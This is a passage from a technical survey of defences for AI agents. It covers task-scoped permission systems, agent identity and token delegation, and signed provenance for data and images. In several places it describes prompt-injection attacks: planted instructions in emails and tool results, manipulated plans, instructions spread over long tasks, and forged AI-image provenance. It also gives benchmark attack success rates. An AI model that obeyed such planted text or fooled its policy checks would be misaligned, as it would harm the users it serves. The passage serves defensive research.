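Many existing permissions have the same weakness. OAuth, the protocol behind most "connect your account" buttons, gives a program a token with scopes, which are named permissions such as one for sending email. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope authorizes a kind of operation regardless of its details, so even a precise request produces a broad permission. It proposes PAuth, a scheme in which the user's stated task authorizes particular operations with particular arguments, and no permission remains afterwards. Surapani and colleagues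 caution that it can be unclear how to divide a task into such operations, and that a manipulated prompt could request more than the user meant.

Consider a user who asks an agent to pay this month's rent. A suitable policy would have three conditions:

- The recipient must be the landlord's account, as stored in a trusted record before the task began.
- The amount must be at most $1,500.
- The agent may make one payment.

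Suppose the agent then proposes these calls, in this order:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $1,450 to an account named in an email | Refused | The recipient doesn't match the record |
| $14,500 to the landlord | Refused | The amount is over the cap |
| $1,450 to the landlord | Allowed | All three conditions hold |
| $1,450 to the landlord again | Refused | The agent has used its one payment |

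ToolFence can enforce the recipient and the single payment, but it fixes the amount at an exact value instead of capping it. Progent, described below, has rules that can express the cap.

A connection can fail after the bank has received a payment order, so ToolFence enforces the one-payment limit by reserving the payment before it sends the call. If the bank confirms the transfer, the permission is used up, and if the transfer verifiably did not happen, the agent gets the permission back. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place until someone finds out what happened, so the agent can't pay twice by retrying.

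Li and colleagues measured how much such conditions matter by tightening the rules step by step on banking tasks. When they checked only the tool, 89.3% of unauthorized calls got through. Also checking the source of the arguments reduced this to 84.5%, checking that the call came at the right stage of the task reduced it to 45.2%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6.0%. No step blocked a legitimate call. But the size of each drop is weak evidence about real attacks, because the researchers had added many calls made at the wrong stage and many repeats of used-up permissions. Their test on a mixed set of attacks is better evidence about the argument checks. In that test, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 24.0% when the argument checks were removed.

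All the unauthorized calls that remained after the last step came from one task, in which the user's own request described the attacker's account as belonging to a "new landlord". The policy correctly enforced what the user had asked for. A trusted record would help only if the attacker had not already persuaded the user to update it.

### Planning before reading

ToolFence has to get its policy from somewhere, and the obvious author is a language model, which an attacker may be able to fool. Its answer is to have a model write the policy before anything untrusted has arrived:

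1. A separate model reads the user's request and a list of tools that the operator has already reviewed. It sees no emails, web pages or tool results, and no descriptions supplied by outside tool makers.
2. It lists the calls the task should need and says where each argument must come from. A sensitive value must match the request or a trusted record, or must appear in a named field of a particular tool's output. The agent may choose arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a note.
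3. Ordinary software replaces anything the model claimed about a tool's effects with the operator's own entry, so the model can't pass off a payment as a harmless read.
4. The agent starts work, and the enforcement point compares each call with the plan.

The enforcement point is a Petri net, a mathematical model in which an action can happen only while the right tokens are present. A call goes through only if

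stage correct ∧ tool and effect permitted ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0,

where ∧ means "and". A tool result can supply a value that the plan told the agent to fetch, such as the amount on a bill, but it can't create a token.

Plans often miss a step. For example, an agent asked to send a reply with a certain file attached may discover that it first has to search a cloud drive. ToolFence records the missing call as a proposal, and a separate model (or the operator) decides whether the user's request requires it. If so, the agent gets permission for that exact call and has to propose it again. When calls couldn't be added to the plan, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence. A fixed plan may therefore stop more tasks from being completed than the attacks do.

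Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks, each with a different kind of attack. These are the results for agents running on the model Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Attack | Attacks that succeeded, without and with ToolFence | Tasks completed when nobody attacked, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in emails, files and web pages | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
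| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | Planted instructions and false memories | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Malicious tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many records in a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

On 200 AgentDojo runs, the average time rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. Most calls match the plan, so no model has to check them. Having a model check every call instead was slower and let slightly more attacks through.

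The AgentLAB result shows that the procedure for extending the plan was vulnerable, even though the plan itself was safe from the attacker. An attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step. The reviewing model may then approve it, sometimes with a broader permission than the step would need.

### Permissions for calendars and web pages

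In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), people grant the permissions instead. AC4A works a little like file permissions on a computer. An application's developer arranges its resources in a hierarchy, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and the user grants an action on some part of it. One permission might allow reading everything in October 2026, and another creating events only on 15 October.

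When the agent makes a call, the application works out which resources it needs. AC4A subtracts the resources the user has granted and refuses the call if any remain. For example, if an agent asks to read the events of 14 and 15 October but may read only those of the 14th, AC4A refuses the call. It checks each kind of action separately, so permission to read doesn't allow deleting. Users can add or remove permissions on a dashboard, and the agent can't change them.

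The same permissions apply to web pages, where the application's developer records which resource each part of a page shows or changes. This helps with browser agents, for which hiding tools doesn't work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another solution, ceLLMate, which checks the requests the browser sends to the website. These requests show whether a click posts a comment or deletes a project, while the click itself is only a position on the screen.

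Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The case studies show that the permissions can work with real services, but do not measure how many attacks the permissions stop or how many tasks they disrupt. AC4A also depends on developers to describe their applications correctly. Even when they do, information can leak. For example, an agent that may see only this week's calendar can guess at next week's from an event marked "weekly".

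### Using permissions that services already publish

AC4A needs every application to cooperate. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already document. If one scope allows everything that another allows, MiniScope places it above the other in a hierarchy.

The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the smallest set of scopes that covers it. The choice isn't obvious, because in Google Calendar more than one scope can authorize 24 of the 37 available operations. MiniScope treats it as an optimization problem. If *x* is 1 for a scope it selects and 0 for any other, it minimizes

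Σ cost(scope) · *x*(scope),

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. The user then approves the result once, for the session or permanently, or refuses it. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and attaches them only to calls that fit the approved scopes.

In Zhu and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The new plan includes deletion, so MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to the mailbox. A user who only wanted a reply may then notice that something is wrong.

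Counting operations is a rough measure of danger, since a scope that allows one irreversible deletion would score lower than one that allows ten harmless reads. Developers can choose other measures. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set of scopes is unique. Two sets may both be sufficient without either containing the other, and then the choice of measure determines which one the agent gets.

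Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests for ten real applications, and it added 1% to 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. They also used it to find six existing connectors with more permissions than they needed. They measured the extent of the permissions, the delay and the burden on users, but not the share of attacks stopped.

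MiniScope also can't distinguish between calls within the same scope. Once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, planted text can change the recipient. A list of allowed tools has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues accept this weakness in order to ask the user fewer questions.

### A policy that can shrink by itself

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines rules about arguments with a policy that changes during the task. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, such as a payment of at most $1,500. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

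A model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Their example runs as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
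3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts to that name only. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it at once.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes to allow sending email. That widens the policy again, and the approver can refuse.

Progent does not ask a model which changes are safe. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only when

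*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. Here it looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If there isn't one, the change is safe to apply.

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both agent and policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, resisted most AgentDojo attacks without Progent, and adding Progent reduced the success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent calls a model after each tool call to decide whether the policy may need changing, which must add some delay.

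These headline figures come from runs in which Progent automatically approved every widening, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing in those runs. The low rates are evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies, but they are little evidence about the guarantee. Refusing every widening stopped more attacks, but it would have left Alice's to-do list undone. No attacks succeeded when a stand-in for a human reviewer checked the first policy and every widening, but the stand-in was assumed never to approve a malicious address.

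| System | Who writes the policy | When it can change | What its designers tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | A model, from the user's request and reviewed tool descriptions | When a reviewer approves a missing step | Four attack benchmarks |
| AC4A | Developers define the resources, and the user grants permissions | When the user changes a permission | Two case studies |
| MiniScope | Software, from published scopes and the agent's plan, with the user's approval | When a plan needs more and the user agrees | Invented requests for ten applications |
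| Progent | A model, from the user's request, plus any fixed rules that people add | During the task, with approval for any widening | Two attack benchmarks and several agent frameworks |

### Can anyone write the policy?

Christodorescu and colleagues raise a problem that affects every system in the table. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can inspect the code to see whether the list is reasonable. An agent has no such developer or fixed code, only a plain-language request that may be vague and may soon change.

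They give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to open issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, and comment that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else on the site. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. Someone has to work out a new policy when the agent's context already contains text that strangers wrote. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose its work.

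Few users could write even the first of these policies, and models make mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions, commercial models did so 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argued that an earlier version of Progent had two weaknesses: hand-written policies are prone to error, and an attacker could plant text in a tool result that leads the model that updates the policy to relax the rules.

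One response is to show the model only trusted text while it writes the policy, as ToolFence does. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents in a system called CapScope. CapScope limits the agent's authority before the agent reads any project files, and helper agents can only receive authority within that limit. This prevents untrusted text from influencing the initial policy, but the model can still misread the request.

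Progent's solver prevents a fooled model from silently widening the policy later, but someone still has to judge each request to widen it. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a careful person might have time to consider each of those. But people may approve requests without considering them. Li and colleagues cite evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

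MiniScope calculates the permissions an agent needs instead of letting the model choose them. But it works from the agent's own plan. If that plan has been manipulated, MiniScope correctly calculates the minimum permissions for the wrong task, and the user again has to notice the mistake.

These replies work well when the request specifies what should happen, as with a payment to a named person. They are weaker when the user asks the agent to follow a document, because legitimate new steps and steps planted by an attacker then appear in the same text, and no rule about widening can distinguish them. ToolFence's results fit this pattern. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but 29.4% did on AgentLAB, where the attacker had a long task in which to make the harmful step look necessary.

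### When permitted calls add up to harm

Even a perfect policy for single calls would leave a gap. Surapani and colleagues draw up seven requirements for authorizing agents:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Every call traces back through a verified chain of principals |
| Explicit delegation | The permitted operations, resources, recipients, time and purpose are in a form that software can check |
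| Monotonic attenuation | Nobody in the chain can pass on more authority than they received |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what the agent can learn from all its calls together |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task ends or changes, and the user can revoke it |
| Runtime enforcement | A control independent of the model can stop or change a call before it happens |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can secretly alter the records, and they lead back to a person |

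The review then rated ten families of existing methods, including OAuth, role-based rules and sandboxes, against each of the seven requirements. At least one family offered substantial or complete coverage of six requirements, within its intended scope. No family offered more than partial coverage of the seventh, aggregation bounds. The ratings are the judgement of two of the review's authors and cover research up to mid-2026.

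Checking calls one at a time can't close this gap. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email. Each call is harmless alone, but together they can leak the file. Reads that are harmless individually can also reveal something in combination, like those of the personal assistant described earlier. ToolFence's limit on uses stops an agent from paying the rent twice, but it doesn't apply to reads, which are how an agent accumulates information.

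Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes prohibiting certain combinations of permissions, much like the ceiling in elastic least privilege. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) looks for dangerous combinations before deployment, including those that arise when several agents in an organization each hold part of the necessary access. Both can catch combinations that somebody has thought to describe. But agents are useful largely because they combine information, and whether a particular combination is harmful depends on what the user asked for. Surapani and colleagues found no system that could work out from a user's request how much the agent should be able to learn from all its permitted reads together.

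## Agent identity and delegated authority

Every check on a tool call depends on knowing whose authority the call uses. Authentication establishes which agent is asking, and authorization determines whether that agent may do this particular thing for this particular person. A service that authenticates an agent correctly can still make a serious mistake in authorization. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token but lack the authority for a specific request.

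### Borrowed logins and shared keys

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it the user's own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern that destroys accountability. The service can't distinguish the agent from the user, so it can't give the agent fewer permissions than the user or block the agent without also blocking the user. It also records everything the agent does as the user's actions. Agents that run on a laptop under the user's account cause the same problem, even if nobody shares a password.

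A shared service account or API key (a secret string that lets software use a service) separates agents from users but not from each other. If five agents use one key and one of them starts deleting records, the key doesn't identify which one, and revoking it stops all five. The key also doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone who finds it in a configuration file or a log can use it.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as principals with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

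Giving each agent its own identity requires deciding what counts as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority delegated to it. One configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Systems that implement SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software, can check each process's properties and then give it a short-lived certificate. The certificate proves that a trusted process is running, but it can't show what the process will do next.

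### One task, five principals

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to a task in a hierarchy with five layers. Suppose an accountant asks an office assistant to summarize October's invoices:

| Layer | In this task | Credential or role |
|---|---|---|
| User | The accountant | An ordinary login, which also covers sending mail and making payments |
| Operator | The accountant's employer, which set up the assistant | Sets a policy that the assistant may read mail but never make payments |
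| Orchestrating agent | The assistant, which plans the work | User: the accountant. Agent: the assistant. Task: summarize October's invoices. Resource: the invoices folder, read only. Expiry: 30 minutes |
| Sub-agent | A helper that adds up the totals | User: the accountant. Agent: the helper, acting for the assistant. Task: add up the totals. Resource: October's attachments, read only. Expiry: 5 minutes |
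| Tool endpoint | The mail server | Checks the helper's credential before releasing an attachment |

Surapani and colleagues describe how a similar task goes wrong. The orchestrating agent reads an email containing a planted request for a payment and passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user only asked for a summary. The sub-agent has a credential for making payments, and the payment service accepts it. In this confused deputy problem spread over several programs, the service authenticates its caller correctly, but nothing in the credential connects the payment to the user's request.

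The usual remedy is the rule, among Surapani and colleagues' seven requirements, that nobody passes on more authority than they received:

*A*(helper) ⊆ *A*(assistant) ⊆ *A*(user) ∩ *A*(operator's policy),

where *A* is the set of operations each party can authorize. If any step could add authority, an attacker would only need to get the request to that step. In the invoice task, an attacker who completely fooled the helper could falsify the total, but could not pay anyone.

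### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

OAuth has a standard procedure for narrowing authority in this way, called token exchange. In the invoice task it would work as follows:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, a token showing that it works for the accountant.
2. It asks for a new token for one service, with read access to one folder.
3. The server checks its own policy and issues a token that expires in 30 minutes. The token names the accountant as its subject and the assistant as the current actor.
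4. The helper later makes a similar exchange. Its token names the helper as the current actor, with the assistant recorded inside as the previous one.

The mail server can then see both the program and the person whose authority it is using. But Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model* that the authorization server's policy determines what it issues. A badly configured server can follow the standard and still grant too much authority.

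An agent also needs an initial credential before it can request others. Surapani and colleagues recommend that this credential only identify the running program, and that authority to act be issued separately for each task. A thief who stole the initial credential could not read any mail with it alone.

Ordinary tokens work for anyone who copies them. The DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard limits this by binding the token to a secret key and requiring a fresh proof of that key with each request. In Silverlock's design, the key stays in the harness, the software that runs the agent and makes its tool calls. The model never receives the key, so planted text can't make it reveal the key. The proof covers the type of request and the address it goes to, but not the body, which would often contain a payment's recipient. The harness therefore has to make sure it sends exactly the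 request it authorized.

Commercial products have begun to support token exchange for agents. FusionAuth, which sells login software, added it in version 1.70. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a long chain of delegations.

### Signing requests to unfamiliar websites

Token exchange requires the service to trust the server that issued the token. An online shop usually has no such arrangement with the browser agents that visit it, and any program can claim in a request to be a well-known company's agent.

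HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request, including a digest of its body. Web Bot Auth applies this to bots and agents. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website, and the agent signs each request and indicates where to find the key. The website receiving the request fetches the key, checks the signature and its expiry time, and decides whether to serve the agent.

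In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began recognizing such signatures. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is human. NIST warns that businesses may still struggle to tell agents from people, especially when users share their logins. It says work on credentials that would bind a consumer's agent to its user is at an early stage.

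A valid signature identifies whoever runs the agent, but it doesn't show which user the agent is working for or whether that user wanted a purchase the agent makes. An agent tricked by a web page will still sign its requests correctly.

### Microsoft, Cloudflare and aiAuthZ

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a permanent identity with a named human owner and a written purpose. Any authority beyond a minimal role is temporary, like a lease in elastic least privilege. Every service the agent calls rechecks the agent's permissions instead of trusting the orchestrating agent.

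Microsoft's guidance describes how teams end up giving agents too much access. They give an agent a broad "Reader" role for a task that seems harmless, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant broader permissions than they intended. The advice is sensible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how well it works.

Cloudflare's design, which Silverlock describes, issues a new credential for each run of a task. When the run starts, software sets a ceiling on its authority:

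ceiling = task template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ resource owner's policy.

Nothing can raise the ceiling during the run, and a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can lower it. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night:

1. The agent starts with permission to fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team.
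2. When the report arrives, the harness keeps it from the model until every enforcement point has removed access to the processor and its support desk.
3. A planted note in a ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case.
4. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses. The network would also block a direct connection.

The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and some numbers in a fixed format, with no free text. The ratchet therefore covers the case where an agent reads something confidential and then sends it out, which separate checks on each call can miss. It will also block some harmless work, particularly if the rules for what counts as protected are coarse. Silverlock presents a reference architecture with an invented example, so there is no evidence yet about how often it would stop attacks or interrupt legitimate tasks.

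The design also assumes that each run has one source of authority, fixed in advance. Suppose an agent serves a team in which Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. If it answers Bob using a discussion that drew on the revenue data, it may leak the figures. If it uses only data that both can see, it becomes much less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't know of any widely deployed system that solves this completely.

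Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, moves the decision to a separate machine, where the agent can neither read nor change the policy. The aiAuthZ gateway also checks the identity of the person behind each message:

1. The user's software signs each message with an HMAC, a keyed hash that requires a secret shared with the gateway. It covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number for one-time use.
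2. The gateway rejects a message if the signature is wrong, the random number has appeared before, or the time is more than 300 seconds off.
3. The agent must cite the latest verified message with every tool call.
4. The gateway applies that user's permissions to the call, including rules about its arguments.

An email can claim that the owner approved an action, but the claim won't change whose permissions apply.

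Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks. Among the models that completed all eight tests, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, no attack reached the tool it targeted. This was nearly guaranteed, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the gateway treated the caller as someone else.

A comparison of nine cases is better evidence for the value of checking identity. The full system blocked all nine, while rules about arguments alone blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. Rules that ignore identity would have to allow the action for both or forbid it for both.

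Signatures don't help when a document misleads an agent that its real owner is using. Kodathala tested this case on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it used a list of known payees to do so. No attack had succeeded against either of the two models without the gateway. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80%.

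The gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools on in two agent programs, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Operators have to either disable such tools or both block the agent's other network routes and keep all its credentials on the gateway.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, raises basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In an August post, NIST argues that organizations should start with existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP, while newer ones develop.

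In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. These are general rules for tokens, which agents also use. A second blog post about agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. But the project is still at the planning stage. In November, NIST was still asking for comments on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, about the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration at all.

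Other standards bodies have several competing drafts. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a third, the AI Identity Management System. An organization that builds on any of these now may have to change its approach later.

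### Revoking authority that an agent has passed on

An operator may need to revoke an agent's authority because its task has ended, a credential has leaked, or someone has changed its model or instructions. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that switching it off doesn't delete its history. They also recommend requiring a new approval when an agent gains a tool. An assistant approved to read a calendar becomes much more powerful if it can also send email, even if nobody has changed its code.

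Revocation is harder once an agent has passed on some of its authority. Suppose the accountant cancels the invoice task after three minutes. The authorization server can stop issuing tokens, but the helper received a five-minute token at minute two. A mail server that checks only the token's signature and expiry will accept it until minute seven. The mail server could instead check the token with the authorization server on every request. This would stop the helper at once, but it would slow every call and make the mail server depend on another service.

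Each token should therefore also expire no later than the one it came from, so that access ends at the latest when the revoked token would have expired. Without that rule, each agent can get a token with a new full lifetime by exchanging its own at a server that hasn't received the revocation. Three successive ten-minute tokens could extend access to almost half an hour.

Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but may interrupt a long task. Surapani and colleagues consider it an open question how quickly one company can learn that another has revoked a credential. Microsoft advises organizations to practise disabling an agent before they need to, and to check that doing so invalidates its tokens.

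### Permissions that become dangerous together

Revocation and narrow tokens deal with one chain of authority at a time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes a search for dangerous combinations that also covers separate agents, which requires working out which agents can influence which others.

The method starts with a tree of the organization's units and resources. The distance between two resources is

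*d* = *F* · 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit containing both, and *F* is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Resources in distant departments therefore score higher than resources in the same office.

One agent can influence another by writing to something the other reads or by communicating with it directly. For a shared resource, the strength of the influence is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The method draws an arrow from the first agent to the second if the strength reaches a threshold the organization has chosen. It then checks for dangerous patterns, such as an arrow from an agent that requests access to the agent that approves the request.

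In the paper's example, a requesting agent writes market-risk reports and submits evidence for a review. A deciding agent reads that evidence and the engineering department's deployment policy, and its approval gives the requesting agent access to a release. The smallest unit containing both the risk report and the deployment policy is Operations, at depth 1, and *F* is 1.75. The influence is

1.75 · 2^−3 = 0.21875,

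which exactly equals the chosen threshold, so the method draws an arrow. The requesting agent can influence a decision about its own access, although neither agent's permissions look alarming separately. In the other direction, the relevant resources both belong to the finance department's controls unit, at depth 3. The influence is only about 0.014, and there is no arrow.

With a slightly higher threshold, the warning would disappear. An arrow also shows only possible influence, so a large organization might get many warnings about agents that never affect each other in practice. The paper illustrates the method with an invented company and doesn't test it on a real one.

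The method also can't find combinations involving unregistered agents, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents. These agents may run on a borrowed login or a shared key, and burdensome registration rules encourage people to create more of them.

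## Authenticating sources of data

An agent with a verified identity and a narrowly scoped token can still do damage if it acts on a forged or mistaken document. Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent fetches a flour mill's price list and uses it to place an order. Cryptography helps answer only three of the four questions that matter about the list.

| Question | What helps | What can still go wrong |
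|---|---|---|
| Who issued the list? | The mill's digital signature | Someone has stolen the mill's key, or the agent trusts the wrong key |
| Has anyone altered it? | The same signature | Someone changed the list before the mill signed it |
| Is it current? | A signed timestamp and an expiry date | The mill has issued a newer list in the meantime |
| Is it true? | Evidence from elsewhere | The mill made a mistake or lied |

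A timestamp authority makes a signed timestamp by signing a document's digest together with the time. This shows that the document existed by then, but not that it is the latest version. An attacker who kept last year's version could serve it to the agent with a valid signature. An expiry date inside the signed text limits how long an old version can be used this way.

A signature is the strongest evidence that a statement is true when the signer controls whether it is true. A flour mill, for example, sets its own prices, so an authentic price list from the mill is usually correct. If the mill also states in that document that its flour contains no pesticide residue, the signature shows only that the mill made the claim.

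### Checking a price list

The agent needs the mill's public key to check the signature. It can't simply take a key from the download, because a forger would include their own. The usual solution is a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a key belongs to a certain name:

1. The mill generates a key pair. A certificate authority checks that the mill controls its web domain and signs a certificate that links the domain to the mill's public key.
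2. The mill adds a version number and an expiry date to the price list, signs it, and gets a timestamp.
3. The agent's harness downloads the list, the signature, the timestamp and the certificate.
4. The harness checks the mill's signature with the key in the certificate.
5. It checks the certificate authority's signature on the certificate. The authority's key is already in the harness's trust store, a list of authorities that the operator or a software maker installed in advance.
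6. It checks that the certificate is still valid, that the authority hasn't revoked it, and that the domain matches the bakery's supplier records.
7. It checks the timestamp, the version and the expiry date, and then passes the text to the model.

Comparing the domain with the supplier records is easy to get wrong, because anyone can register a lookalike domain and get a genuine certificate for it. If the model takes the domain from a search result or an email, a forger's list can pass every other check. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should run the checks, because a model might accept a claim in the document that the signature is valid.

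A bad entry in the trust store can let an attacker impersonate other sources. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes a certificate authority whose key, shipped with the Netscape browser in March 1999, was only 512 bits long. Researchers broke a key of that size later that year, but Netscape didn't remove this one until 2002. In 2026, McPherrin recovered the private key with a desktop computer. Anyone who had recovered it while Netscape still trusted the authority could have issued convincing certificates for other people's websites.

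### What C2PA signs

For images, audio and video, the main standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Photoshop and some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras support it. A C2PA file carries a manifest, a signed block of metadata with assertions about how the content was made and edited. The manifest also contains a hash of the file's bytes, so the signature covers both the assertions and the exact content they describe.

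Because the hash covers the exact bytes, changing any of them breaks the link. Many C2PA workflows therefore add an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect.

| What someone does to an image | What happens to the manifest | What happens to the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the file exactly | It stays valid | It stays |
| Removes the metadata | It disappears | It stays |
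| Recompresses or converts the image | The hash no longer matches, even if the image looks the same | It usually stays |
| Edits the image in C2PA software | The software can sign a new manifest | It usually stays |
| Regenerates the image with an AI model to remove the watermark | It disappears or stops matching | It may disappear |

A watermark can also carry an identifier that lets software find a lost manifest in an online store. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends combining a watermark with a manifest in this way. It rejects using perceptual hashes to recognize images when high-confidence results are needed. A perceptual hash stays similar when an image changes only slightly, but attackers can craft a different image that matches the hash and so inherits someone else's provenance.

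Young and colleagues also doubt the manifests from ordinary offline cameras. They think high confidence requires guarding the signing with a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware.

These methods work less well for text, which is most of what agents read. C2PA can cover text only in formats that hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents, and paraphrasing can destroy a text watermark.

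### An AI image with a valid record of human editing

Young and colleagues caution that valid provenance does not prove that content is true. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) show how misleading such provenance can be in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and gave each an invisible watermark identifying it as AI-made.

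They then signed two copies of every image. The honest manifest recorded that Stable Diffusion XL had created the image and labelled it as the output of a trained algorithm. The misleading manifest recorded only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the label. All 500 misleading manifests passed the cryptographic check, while the watermark detector still identified every image as AI-made. When they submitted one image to a public verification website, the site showed it as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one.

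The researchers didn't break any cryptography. A C2PA manifest contains the signer's claims, and the signer may lie or leave something out. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that an image came from AI.

The misleading manifest omitted a field and also named a photo editor that hadn't been used. Nemecek and colleagues describe only the missing field as the difference between the manifests, but their test included a false statement as well as an omission. They signed the manifests with a certificate they had issued themselves, and the website warned that it didn't recognize the issuer. An agent that accepted only signers on a trusted list would have rejected these manifests. Nemecek and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that someone could avoid the warning by opening an AI image in Photoshop, editing it lightly and exporting it with a trusted signature.

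Their remedy is to check the watermark against the manifest and flag any image that has an AI watermark but a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. The detector reads a 256-bit message from the pixels and counts the watermark as present if more than 75% of the bits are correct. An image without a watermark scores about 50% by chance.

This check classified all 3,500 test images correctly. The researchers had compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of 1,500 of them before signing, and the lowest score among these was 90.2%. But the check only works on AI images with a watermark that the detector can read. Without one, the misleading manifest would be the only evidence left. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found adequate watermarking in just 38% of AI image generators.

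### Signed chains of sources for web pages

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, want to extend C2PA to web pages. Publishers would offer each page in a second format, designed for agents, with a certificate that contains:

- the publisher's verified identity
- a hash of the text
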